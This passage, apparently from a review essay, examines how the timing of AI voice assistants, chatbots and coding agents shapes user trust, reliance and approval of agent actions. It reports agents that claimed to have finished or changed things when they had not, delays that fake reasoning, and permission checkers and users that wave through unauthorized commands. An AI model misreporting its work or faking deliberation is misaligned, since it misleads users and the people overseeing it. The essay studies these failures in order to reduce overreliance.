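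Users can't easily tell how much of a delay is spent on reasoning. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured a median delay of 0.31 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its lowest thinking setting and 0.74 seconds at its highest. That difference is less than a third of the network delay that He and colleagues measured for GPT-Live. GPT-Live also hands its deeper reasoning to a separate model, so how soon it starts speaking may be a poor guide to how long the reasoning takes.

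Even a user who could measure thinking time exactly might draw the wrong conclusion from it, because systems that adjust their effort think longest about the hardest questions. Suppose a chatbot answers easy questions immediately and gets 95 percent of them right. It would get 40 percent of hard questions right if it answered immediately, but thinking for 20 seconds raises that to 70 percent. The slow answers are still less accurate than the quick ones, so a user would be wrong to trust them more. A longer wait is a good sign only when comparing answers to equally hard questions, and users often can't judge the difficulty of a question they need to ask.

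## Whether good timing changes reliance or only liking

A machine's timing is usually a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Timing leads to overtrust only if people act on it, and the four views differ on whether they do. According to the first three, timing changes how often people accept a wrong answer. Skeptics expect it to change mainly how much people like the system.

Ratings and preferences can't show whether good timing makes people rely on AI more or only like it more. In Tan and colleagues' study, longer waits made replies seem more thoughtful but didn't detectably change trust. The compar:IA votes recorded only which answer people preferred, and Guyton's students sometimes reported relying more on a rude assistant than on a polite one. Other experiments come closer to measuring reliance. One counted how often people believed wrong answers after a short or a long wait.

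### Slow agents seem less competent

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality while returning a shirt, checking in to a hotel and doing research at a museum. A language model wrote the characters' replies during the conversation. Each character took about 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. During the wait, some did nothing, some showed a loading icon with a sound, and others made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

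People answered six questions after each character, and longer delays made all six ratings worse. The table shows partial eta squared, the share of the variation in each rating that delay accounted for after setting aside variation due to other factors.

| Rating | Variation due to delay |
|---|---|
| Quick to respond | 42% |
| Good impression | 13% |
| Engagement | 11% |
| Willingness to interact again | 7% |
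| Competence | 7% |
| Discomfort | 2% |

Competence is the rating closest to reliability, but people rated whether the agent was "reliable, competent, and interactive" in a single question. A character that takes 6.5 seconds to answer is less interactive, so people could have rated it lower without thinking it more likely to be wrong. Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays affect trust, though none of their other questions were about anything close to trust.

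The thinking gestures made the 4- and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but didn't significantly raise the characters' perceived competence at any delay. At the end, 49 of the 54 people agreed that the characters had understood them, although six of the nine characters had taken four seconds or more to reply. People can apparently feel understood despite pauses that would be awkward between strangers, at least if the replies fit. The question covered all nine characters at once, so we can't tell whether people felt better understood by the faster ones.

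### Pauses that make people feel heard

Silence can also improve people's impressions of a chatbot. *Hear You in Silence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from ten videos of counselors listening to clients. The counselors answered direct requests for advice immediately, waited two or three seconds before asking someone to clarify a vague remark, and sometimes stayed silent for up to 16 seconds when a client was in distress. The team built a text chatbot that timed its pauses similarly. Twenty-five people used it to discuss a career problem and a relationship problem, and another 25 used a chatbot that always replied as soon as it could.

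In the career conversations, people rated the chatbot with pauses higher for listening (5.74 against 5.05 out of 7) and for *affective trust*, the feeling that it cared about them (5.45 against 4.73). Neither rating rose significantly in the relationship conversations. *Cognitive trust*, confidence in the chatbot's competence and advice, didn't change significantly in either set of conversations.

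This is roughly what skeptics would predict, since the pauses made people feel better about the chatbot without making them more confident in what it said. But with 25 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The difference in listening was about 0.7, so an effect on cognitive trust of the same size could have gone unnoticed. One participant did say that when the chatbot paused before advising against checking a partner's phone, its advice was "more convincing than if it had responded quickly".

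The pauses may not fully explain the warmer feelings either. During some of them, the screen showed "Assistant is reflecting quietly", while the other chatbot showed only "Thinking..." or "Answering...". The two chatbots also had different instructions for writing their replies. Jiang and colleagues checked that the replies had similar content on average, but they could still have differed in tone. Several rating questions also mentioned the chatbot's response pace, which could have led people to credit the pace for whatever they liked.

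Feeling understood by a machine can have very little to do with its accuracy. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested a chatbot that estimates people's emotions and offers support. Over two weeks, 19 people used it in 1,093 sessions. In each session, the chatbot estimated how pleasant, intense and controllable the person's feelings were on scales from 1 to 9, and the person rated the same three things without seeing its estimates. On average, people rated how understood they felt at 5.45 out of 7.

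If feeling understood depended on how well the chatbot read people's emotions, people should have felt less understood when its estimates were further off. There was little sign of this. For estimates of pleasantness, the correlation between error and feeling understood plausibly lay between −0.17 and 0.15. Even at −0.17, error would account for less than 3 percent of the variation in how understood people felt.

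Fourteen of the 19 said they valued the chatbot's clarifying and follow-up questions. Such questions depend on what the person has just said, so contingency may have helped people feel understood, but Quan and colleagues didn't vary the timing or the questions and had no comparison group. The chatbot could also have understood someone's situation quite well and still been two points off on a nine-point scale. The result shows that felt understanding is a poor measure of one kind of accuracy, but not that people who felt understood followed bad advice.

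### Which kind of trust goes with reliance

If good timing makes a system seem caring but not more competent, it could lead to overreliance if people rely on systems because they seem caring. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although the study varied warmth, not timing.

In one study, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city that was planning automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended a reserve budget in case the project went wrong, but this would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. For some people, the assistant was warm, with friendly greetings, praise and emojis. For some, it also explained its arguments in terms of their job or hobbies.

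Of the people who first approved the budget, 54 to 60 percent in each group rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor the personal explanations had a detectable effect on this rate. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to end up rejecting the budget (standardized coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). Emotional trust (how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant) didn't predict their decision once trust in its competence was controlled for.

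Taken with Jiang and colleagues' results, this favors the skeptics, because well-placed pauses raised a kind of trust that had no detectable link with reliance. But each step of this argument is weak. People rated their trust after making the final decision, so someone who had followed the assistant may have called it competent to justify that choice. The two kinds of trust were also strongly correlated (nearly 0.8), so it's hard to tell which one matters. And people didn't place significantly more trust of either kind in the warm assistant, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when friendliness does raise trust.

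There was also no correct decision about the budget. Yazan and colleagues could measure reliance, but not overreliance.

Timing might change what people do without changing either kind of trust, as the view about checking implies. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites earlier work in which features of a task changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they said they trusted it. A questionnaire would miss such an effect, so researchers need to count the wrong answers people accept.

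### Belief in wrong answers after short and long waits

In a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) did this with both text and speech. Lavnikevich wrote 100 questions and paired each with a fixed answer, supposedly from an AI. Half of the answers were wrong but plausible. One wrong answer was that Saturn, rather than Jupiter, has the shortest day of any planet in the solar system.

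In the first experiment, 36 people clicked a button to send each question and then read the answer. In the second, 34 people read the question aloud, pressed a button and heard the answer in a synthetic voice. The answer came after either 0.4 or 6 seconds. People then said whether they believed it, knowing that half the answers were wrong.

Lavnikevich expected people to believe quick answers more often when the question was simple, and slow answers more often when it was complex. This follows from the idea that people compare a wait with the time they think the task should take.

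| Answers believed | After 0.4 seconds | After 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text, simple questions | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| Text, complex questions | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Speech, simple questions | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| Speech, complex questions | 71.7% | 68.7% |

The text results followed the expected pattern, but it wasn't significant. The advantage of a quick answer was 4.9 points larger for simple questions than for complex ones (plausible range about −2 to 12, calculated from the reported test). In speech, people believed quick answers slightly more often for both kinds of question, by an average of 2.3 points (plausible range about −1 to 6).

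These figures combine right and wrong answers, but in the text experiment, belief in wrong answers can't have differed by more than about 2 points between the two delays. People believed almost exactly the same share of answers after both delays, so if they had believed more wrong answers, they would also have believed fewer right ones. That would have made their judgments less accurate, and accuracy differed by only 1 or 2 points.

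Both groups believed far too many answers whatever the delay.

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers believed | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Wrong answers believed | 56.6% | 61.8% |
| All answers believed | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Criterion, c | −0.38 | −0.48 |

When half of the answers are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is zero, which means favoring neither belief nor disbelief. Participants leaned toward belief even though they knew the error rate, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence of overtrust, but timing had little to do with it. Something about the answers themselves, such as their fluent wording, may have mattered more. The higher rate for speech doesn't show that a voice is more convincing, because different people took part in the two experiments.

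The thesis leaves open the possibility that timing matters when people are unsure. Lavnikevich sorted the questions into three groups by how many people had believed the answer. For simple questions in the middle group, people believed quick answers more often than slow ones, by 9 points in the text experiment and 7 in the speech experiment. But these were only a few of the many comparisons in the thesis. In speech, complex questions whose answers few people believed showed a gap of almost 10 points in the opposite direction from the prediction.

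The experiments weren't a good test of the view that speed discourages checking. Participants had 13 seconds to judge a written answer and 7 to judge a spoken one, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, so hardly anyone could have checked an answer after either delay. In the text experiment, people took 0.15 to 0.25 seconds longer to decide after a long wait, which is consistent with this view, but they weren't noticeably more accurate.

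The experiments also weren't much like a conversation. In the speech experiment, 25 of the 34 participants disagreed that it felt like a real one. The 0.4-second delay began only when they pressed the button after reading the question, so the silence they heard was longer than 0.4 seconds. If very short gaps have a special effect because they resemble those in human conversation, this experiment may not have produced it. Participants were also unpaid and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer.

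### Experiments on taking advice

In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) ran a laboratory experiment in which 116 students received advice from an AI, some after a short response time and others after a long one. The students had a financial incentive, and people may be more careful when a mistake costs them money. Students showed less *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, when the response time was long. This was true both for tasks that called for quick, intuitive thinking and for tasks that needed slower thought.

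Efendić and colleagues found the opposite for slow algorithmic predictions. Both results could be right if the students expected the AI to need more time than Efendić and colleagues' participants expected an algorithm to need.

Two older experiments also found that some delay helps. According to Lavnikevich, medium delays of 5 to 10 seconds were the most persuasive in Moon's 1999 experiment. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm more and followed it more often when it gave accurate advice slowly.

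These experiments show that timing can change what people do with advice, which counts against the view that it affects only how much they like the system. They don't show that timing makes people accept more wrong advice. Following accurate advice more often is an improvement, and so is overcoming a reluctance to use a good algorithm. The experiments also give little support to the idea that prompt responses cause overtrust, because in three of the four cases people were more willing to follow the slower system.

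### The missing experiment

A better test would vary the timing of spoken answers while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could record the answers in advance, so that each one has identical words and an identical voice whenever it plays. They could then start it at one of several gaps after the person stops speaking:

- 0.2 seconds, the typical gap between people
- 1 second, about what a fast voice agent might achieve
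- 2.5 seconds, close to the waits that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured
- 6 seconds, the longer delay in Lavnikevich's experiments

The assistant should also have two levels of accuracy, such as 80 and 50 percent, because a change that looks good at one level may be useless at the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why. Participants got advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations and what each type of data pointed to.

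| | Overall advice only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct responses to the advice | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the additions, people responded correctly to the advice more often, mostly because they followed the AI more and it was usually right. They followed right and wrong advice more by similar amounts, and d′ barely changed, from about 0.31 to 0.38. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, they would have responded correctly in 55.8 percent of cases without the additions and 56.4 percent with them. Prompt replies could easily have the same effect, and an experiment that used only an accurate assistant would make them look helpful.

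People can learn how accurate an assistant is only if they find out when it was wrong. In a second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants never saw the correct answers. A chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer in four conversations persuaded them 89 percent of the time in the next one, compared with 90 percent for a chatbot that had been right every time. Researchers should therefore reveal the answers after each session to only some participants. If people rely on timing when they don't know how accurate an assistant is, timing should have more influence on those who never see the answers.

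The main outcome would be the share of wrong answers that people accept. Researchers would also record the share of right answers accepted, so that they can calculate d′ and the criterion. Participants should earn money for correct decisions, be able to check an answer by spending a little extra time, and say at the end of each session how often they think the assistant was wrong. A separate group could answer the same questions without the assistant, to show how often people would have been wrong anyway.

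The four views predict different results.

| View | Wrong answers accepted as the gap grows | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Promptness is a sign of understanding | Fewer | People think the assistant is wrong more often |
| A wait is a sign of thought | More, at least for hard questions | People think the assistant is wrong less often |
| Speed discourages checking | Fewer | People check more, without changing their estimate of its errors |
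| Timing matters little | About the same | Acceptance depends on accuracy, if people learn the answers |

Testing people over several sessions would show whether the effect fades or grows with experience. Each session would need new questions, since people would otherwise remember the answers.

### How many people it would take

In the simplest version, each person judges one wrong answer, which comes promptly for one group and slowly for the other. Suppose that prompt replies raise acceptance from 60 to 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs n people, where

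n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, the squared sum is 7.84, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the denominator is 0.01. This gives 353 people per group, or 706 in total. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many people.

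The number is so large because a single yes or no is weak evidence about a person. Someone who would accept 60 percent of wrong answers in the long run still has a 40 percent chance of rejecting the only one in the experiment. If the same person judges 20 wrong answers, much of this random variation averages out.

Twenty judgments from one person are worth less than one judgment from each of 20 people, however, because some people are more credulous than others. Let ρ be the share of the variation in judgments that comes from such lasting differences between people. With m judgments each, the number of people needed in each group is

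353 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If each person judges 20 wrong answers, this comes to about 52 people when ρ is 0.1 and about 119 when ρ is 0.3. Adding more judgments per person helps less and less, since the number of people can never fall below 353 × ρ, which is about 35 when ρ is 0.1 and 106 when ρ is 0.3.

Researchers can use even fewer participants by giving everyone both prompt and slow replies. A credulous person accepts more wrong answers at both speeds, so this tendency cancels out when researchers compare that person's results at the two speeds. The remaining variation comes from chance and any differences in how strongly timing affects each person.

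| Design | People in total if ρ = 0.1 | People in total if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one wrong answer each | 706 | 706 |
| Two groups, 20 wrong answers each | 104 | 238 |
| Everyone gets both speeds, 10 wrong answers at each | 40 | 33 |

The last row is a rough calculation that assumes the effect of timing varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. But Lavnikevich's speech experiment shows that collecting many judgments from each person does reduce the number of people needed. With 34 people and up to 100 judgments from each, it estimated the effect of delay on belief with a standard error of about 1.8 points. An experiment with one judgment per person would have needed roughly 2,700 people to match that precision. Lavnikevich's experiment was therefore very unlikely to miss a 10-point change in the share of answers people believed. It could have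 missed a change of 2 or 3 points, which might still matter for a system with millions of users.

An experiment should use enough questions, because a result based on only five wrong answers might depend on something peculiar to those five, however many people judged them. Each answer should also come promptly for some people and slowly for others, as in Lavnikevich's experiments, so that the prompt answers aren't more plausible to begin with.

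Giving everyone both speeds has a disadvantage too. People notice the contrast, as 29 of the 36 participants in Lavnikevich's text experiment did, and they may start to judge each reply against the last one. A real voice assistant usually keeps about the same pace from day to day. If a steady, easy rhythm makes people stop paying attention, as constant reliability did in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments, mixing the speeds could remove the effect researchers are looking for.

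Some participants would therefore have to use an assistant that always replies at the same speed, so the experiment would need separate groups. Four gaps and two levels of accuracy would make eight groups, or about 420 to 950 people on the figures above. At 80 percent accuracy, each person would need to judge 100 answers to see 20 wrong ones. Lavnikevich's participants judged that many in about an hour, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible.

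## How to set the timing of voice assistants, chatbots and copilots

Developers have to choose a timing before anyone has run that experiment, and the four views imply different choices. If people take promptness as a sign of understanding, a system shouldn't seem more attentive than it is. If people take a wait as a sign of thought, the system shouldn't delay answers just to seem thoughtful. If speed discourages checking, the system should slow people down before they accept an answer that matters. If timing matters little, developers should pick whatever pace people find comfortable and put their effort into accuracy.

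The advice conflicts most over whether to slow every reply, because a wait that encourages checking may also make a weak answer seem carefully thought out. The effect probably depends largely on whether the wait comes before or after the answer appears. If it comes before, people have nothing to check and may conclude that the machine is thinking. A pause afterward is harder to mistake for thought, and people can use it to examine the answer.

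### Pausing before or after the answer

Srinivasan and Thomason tested two 10-second delays with laypeople who answered science questions and rated their trust in the AI out of 10 after each one. Whenever trust was below 5, one group saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the next advice. Whenever trust was above 8, another group got the advice immediately but had to wait 10 seconds before making a final choice.

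The pause after the advice reduced overreliance. The thinking message, during which the AI did no extra reasoning, didn't help people use the advice better. This comparison is weak evidence about where to put a pause, because the message was for people who trusted the AI too little, the pause was for people who trusted it a great deal, and each group had only 30 people.

Both were forms of *trust-adaptive assistance*, in which an assistant changes its behavior as the user's trust changes. In the main experiments, which also included doctors making diagnoses, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was low, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Inappropriate reliance (the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting right advice) fell by 9 to 38 percent at moments of low trust and by 19 to 36 percent at moments of high trust. Showing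 the explanations every time helped less. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time, because people who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice.

The explanations also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1. At moments of high trust, people who had disagreed with a wrong answer switched to it 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent when the model didn't adapt.

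This would be hard to copy in an everyday assistant, because the user's level of trust is unknown. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from interaction records, their best estimate correlated only moderately with reported trust (0.51), and none of their methods detected very high or low trust well. Slowing down users who rightly trust an accurate system also mostly wastes their time.

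### Voice assistants

A short gap before the assistant replies lets people know it has taken its turn, so they are less likely to start talking over it. There is little evidence that a short gap also makes them accept many more wrong answers. In Lavnikevich's speech experiment, people believed quick answers only about 2 points more often. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the gap short and to be cautious about what happens after it.

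Xu and colleagues distinguish the end of a person's speech from the *commitment boundary*, the point at which the system lets its interpretation change a plan, a stored record or the outside world. An assistant can start speaking almost at once but wait to book a flight until the user has had a chance to correct the destination. They also want systems to check whether an action worked and tell the user. That check would have caught the error in Ray and colleagues' tests, where an agent said it had changed a shipping address when it hadn't.

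OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* similarly advises developers to set clear rules for when a voice agent must ask for confirmation before taking an action that changes data. It also recommends *preambles*, short phrases that come before the answer, to avoid awkward silence. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2, the model the guide covers, uses low reasoning effort by default to keep latency down. This default suits small talk better than questions about medicines.

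The same article gives two examples of what the model can say while it works. "Checking your calendar", said during a lookup, explains the wait and names the source, so the user can say if it's the wrong calendar. "Let me check that" is vaguer, and if it comes before every answer, it suggests a check that may not be happening, as with Ultravox's fillers. A phrase that names an action should start when the action starts.

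In another guide, OpenAI tells developers to have the model vary its phrases so that it doesn't sound robotic. Varied phrases are more pleasant to hear, but a fixed phrase might mislead people less. Users would soon learn that it just means "working", while a new phrase each time sounds like a response to their particular request. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The user's backchannels, such as "uh huh", are a more urgent problem than the assistant's. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, analyzed videos of museum visitors with a robot and of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home while they played cards or read the newspaper. Anything these people said might set off an unwanted reply, and they adjusted how they talked because of that risk. An assistant that doesn't reply to an "uh huh" helps people coordinate without giving a false impression of itself.

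An assistant can say "mm-hm" to show someone in the middle of a long explanation that it is still listening. But a timer can trigger the sound, as Gedeus and colleagues' avatar showed, and the person may take it to mean that the system has followed everything so far. A soft tone would also show that the assistant is listening, with less risk of that misunderstanding. If the assistant needs to show that it heard a particular detail, it can repeat the detail or ask about it.

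| What the assistant does | How it helps | What it may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Starts speaking quickly | Shows whose turn it is | That it followed the question |
| Plays a soft tone | Shows that it is still listening | Very little |
| Says "mm-hm" | Invites the user to go on | That it has understood so far |
| Says "Let me check that" | Fills a silence | That a check has begun |
| Says "Checking your calendar" during a lookup | Explains the wait | That the lookup will succeed |
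| Asks "OxyContin and alcohol, is that right?" | Exposes misheard words | That it knows the answer |
| Asks "What dose do you take?" | Gets missing information | That it will use the information properly |

Repeating the request would probably have helped the person who asked Siri about drinking on OxyContin. If Siri had first said that it had recognized a request for an alarm, the participant might have noticed that the question about alcohol was missing. But repeating a drug's name correctly doesn't show that a system has any information about the drug. Repetition also takes time, so it makes most sense for names, numbers and anything the assistant is about to change.

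### Artificial delays in chatbots

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might pace replies, even when the model could respond faster. But this would raise people's opinion of the answers without making the answers better.

Tan and colleagues also found that only five of the 140 participants who noticed a delay described using it productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question. They propose giving people something to do during the wait, such as saying what they expect the answer to include. This seems better than an empty wait, and it resembles the cognitive forcing that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

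Tan and colleagues are themselves uneasy about artificial delay. They place it between deception and *positive friction*, a small slowdown that gets people to think. From Shi's classification of deceptive designs they take the term *performative deliberation*, which describes timing that imitates mental effort and so leads users to credit a system with reasoning it hasn't done. They worry that novices would be the most likely to overtrust slow answers, and that even a short artificial wait could be dangerous in urgent medical work. They think a delay from real computation needs little justification, but that developers who use pacing to influence how people interpret an answer should disclose it or let users control it.

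A delay meant to reduce mistakes by giving people time to check doesn't need to be hidden. A screen could display "You can accept this in 10 seconds. Please check the dose", and the pause would work just as well, perhaps better. A delay meant to make the model look thoughtful would lose its point if the screen displayed "This answer was ready nine seconds ago". Disclosure therefore helps separate the two purposes, though it may not remove the effect completely, because people can still be swayed by a delay they know about.

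"Thinking" indicators should also report something that happened and give the user a reason to look further, as in "Searched three pages, two of which disagree." The panel promising expertise in Cox and colleagues' experiment did neither.

Streaming is a harder case. Visitors to compar:IA preferred streamed answers, so a developer might want to stream stored answers at the usual pace. If streaming just makes text easier to read, this is only formatting, like adding paragraph breaks, but if people take it as a sign that the AI is working on the answer, it's a small deception. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell which is true, so a fair compromise would be to stream the answer at reading speed, label it as stored, and let users skip to the full text.

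### When a copilot should make a suggestion

Coding assistants often offer code that nobody asked for, so their timing affects whether programmers read it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) studied nine developers who used an assistant in their normal work for two months. The assistant first made suggestions after every keystroke, then after a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally after a pause that adapted to the developer.

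| | Suggestions | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The drop in instant dismissals explains very little of the rise in acceptance. Excluding those dismissals, developers accepted 267 of 5,007 suggestions in the first phase, which is still only 5.3 percent. Perhaps developers are ready to read when they pause typing, and the model also has more code to work from by then. The phases ran one after another, so practice could have contributed too. Acceptance also doesn't show that the code was correct.

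The adaptive version is a bit worrying because it speeds up as developers accept more suggestions. For someone writing new code, the delay moves toward 0.8 seconds if they accept everything and toward 1.4 seconds if they accept nothing. Srinivasan and Thomason's results favor slowing people down when their trust is high, which is nearly the opposite. A tool that tunes its timing to acceptance responds the same way whether a developer is getting good code or has stopped reading it.

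Breaks between tasks may be a better time to interrupt. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers who spent five days using an assistant that offered unrequested advice on code quality. Developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that came after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62 percent of those that came just after declining an AI edit. The assistant in *CodingGenie* (2025) similarly holds back its suggestions until a timer shows that the programmer has stopped changing code.

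Kuo and colleagues found that developers took 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for help they had asked for. They see this as a sign that the suggestions fitted the developers' thinking. The shorter time could also mean that developers looked at the suggestions less carefully, and the study didn't measure how many bad ones they accepted.

### Approving an agent's actions

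Agents that run commands can do damage before anyone reads their code, so many of them ask for permission first. But people can approve a request without really checking it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove people are careless.

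In a more revealing experiment described on the same page, 1,053 paid testers were each asked, partway through a coding session, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session looks a lot like complacency.

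Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still did. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much developers used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to explain it.

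Many users turn off approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic figures summarized in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Wu and colleagues cite research in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so part of the increase may come from users switching from approving each step to watching the agent work.

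More pauses are therefore unlikely to help unless people have something worth checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. A list of the files it would delete would be much easier to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Rejecting a plan is partly a matter of taste, but people evidently object when they can see what they are agreeing to.

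Agents can also ask for approval less often. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which an agent can read logs freely but needs the user's approval to submit a job. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox (a closed-off workspace) and asks only when it needs to go outside. Developers want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted an agent to check in before changing critical code, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when their instructions were ambiguous.

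Automated checks can replace some of the remaining prompts, but they can also miss unauthorized actions. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the checkers in three coding agents wrongly approved 54 to 93 percent of actions that went beyond the user's request. This is consistent with Anthropic's 89 percent, because a command can look harmless even if the user never authorized it. Users can help by saying at the start what the agent must not touch.

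### When an agent returns after hours of work

In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) after it finished at 5 a.m. The agent might have spent those seven hours testing carefully or repeating the same mistake, and the finishing time doesn't show which.

The agent's own report isn't enough either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 percent of developers often encountered agents that reported that they had finished when parts were missing or broken. Fifty-five percent found large changes hard to review, and only 20 percent kept or examined a log of what their agents did.

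A user who comes back in the morning needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's summary. Test results from a separate system and a log that includes failed and blocked actions would help. The agent should also list its assumptions and anything it left undone, and split its changes into pieces small enough to read. Some checks can't wait until morning. If the agent is going to delete data at 2 a.m., it should get approval before the user goes to bed or leave that step for later.

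### Comparing three remedies

Developers who want a copilot's users to catch more errors could delay every suggestion, delay only low-confidence suggestions, or require a check before consequential changes. The numbers in this comparison are invented.

A programmer gets 100 suggestions, and 10 of them are wrong. Twenty of the suggestions change stored data, and two of those are wrong. An ordinary error that the programmer misses takes 20 minutes to repair, and one that damages stored data takes 300 minutes. Without any remedy, the programmer catches 20 percent of errors.

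- **Uniform delay:** The programmer must wait 12 seconds before accepting any suggestion, which takes 20 minutes in total and raises the share of errors caught to 30 percent.
- **Delay tied to uncertainty:** The system is unsure about 20 suggestions, which include five of the wrong ones, one of them affecting stored data. A 60-second pause on each also takes 20 minutes in total, and the programmer catches 60 percent of the errors among them.
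- **Required check:** The programmer must test each of the 20 data changes on a copy first. Each test takes 3 minutes, or 60 minutes in total, and catches 90 percent of the errors in those changes.

| | Minutes spent waiting or checking | Errors caught, of 10 | Data errors caught, of 2 | Minutes of later repairs | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 608 | 608 |
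| Uniform delay | 20 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 532 | 552 |
| Delay tied to uncertainty | 20 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 456 | 476 |
| Required check | 60 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 188 | 248 |

The fractions are averages over many such sets of 100. For example, when the delay is tied to uncertainty, the programmer catches 60 percent of five errors and 20 percent of the other five, or four in total.

The required check takes three times as long as either delay and catches fewer errors than the delay tied to uncertainty, but the programmer loses by far the least time overall with it because it catches the errors that take longest to repair. If every error took only 20 minutes to repair, the programmer would lose 140 minutes with the delay tied to uncertainty, 160 with either a uniform delay or no remedy, and 192 with the required check. A required check is therefore a poor choice for code that is quick to fix.

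Tying the delay to uncertainty works only if the system knows when it is likely to be wrong. If it picked the 20 suggestions to delay at random, the programmer would catch 2.8 errors, slightly fewer than with a uniform delay. The programmer might also check less carefully when there is no pause. If they caught only 10 percent of the errors in the other 80 suggestions, the total caught would fall from 4.0 to 3.5. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment doesn't settle how well this remedy would work, because its pauses depended on the user's trust, not the system's uncertainty.

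The pause also needs to come after the suggestion appears, with the reason for it. If the pause came first, the system would wait longest before showing its weakest suggestions, and a programmer who takes a wait as a sign of thought would trust those most.

A copilot can combine the two better remedies. Suppose four of the 20 uncertain suggestions also change stored data and get the test instead of the pause. Waiting and checking then take 76 minutes, the programmer catches five errors, and the total loss falls to 232 minutes. Most of that benefit depends on the assumption that the test catches 90 percent of data errors. If the required check were only an approval box, and programmers caught errors no more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, programmers would do no better than with no remedy.
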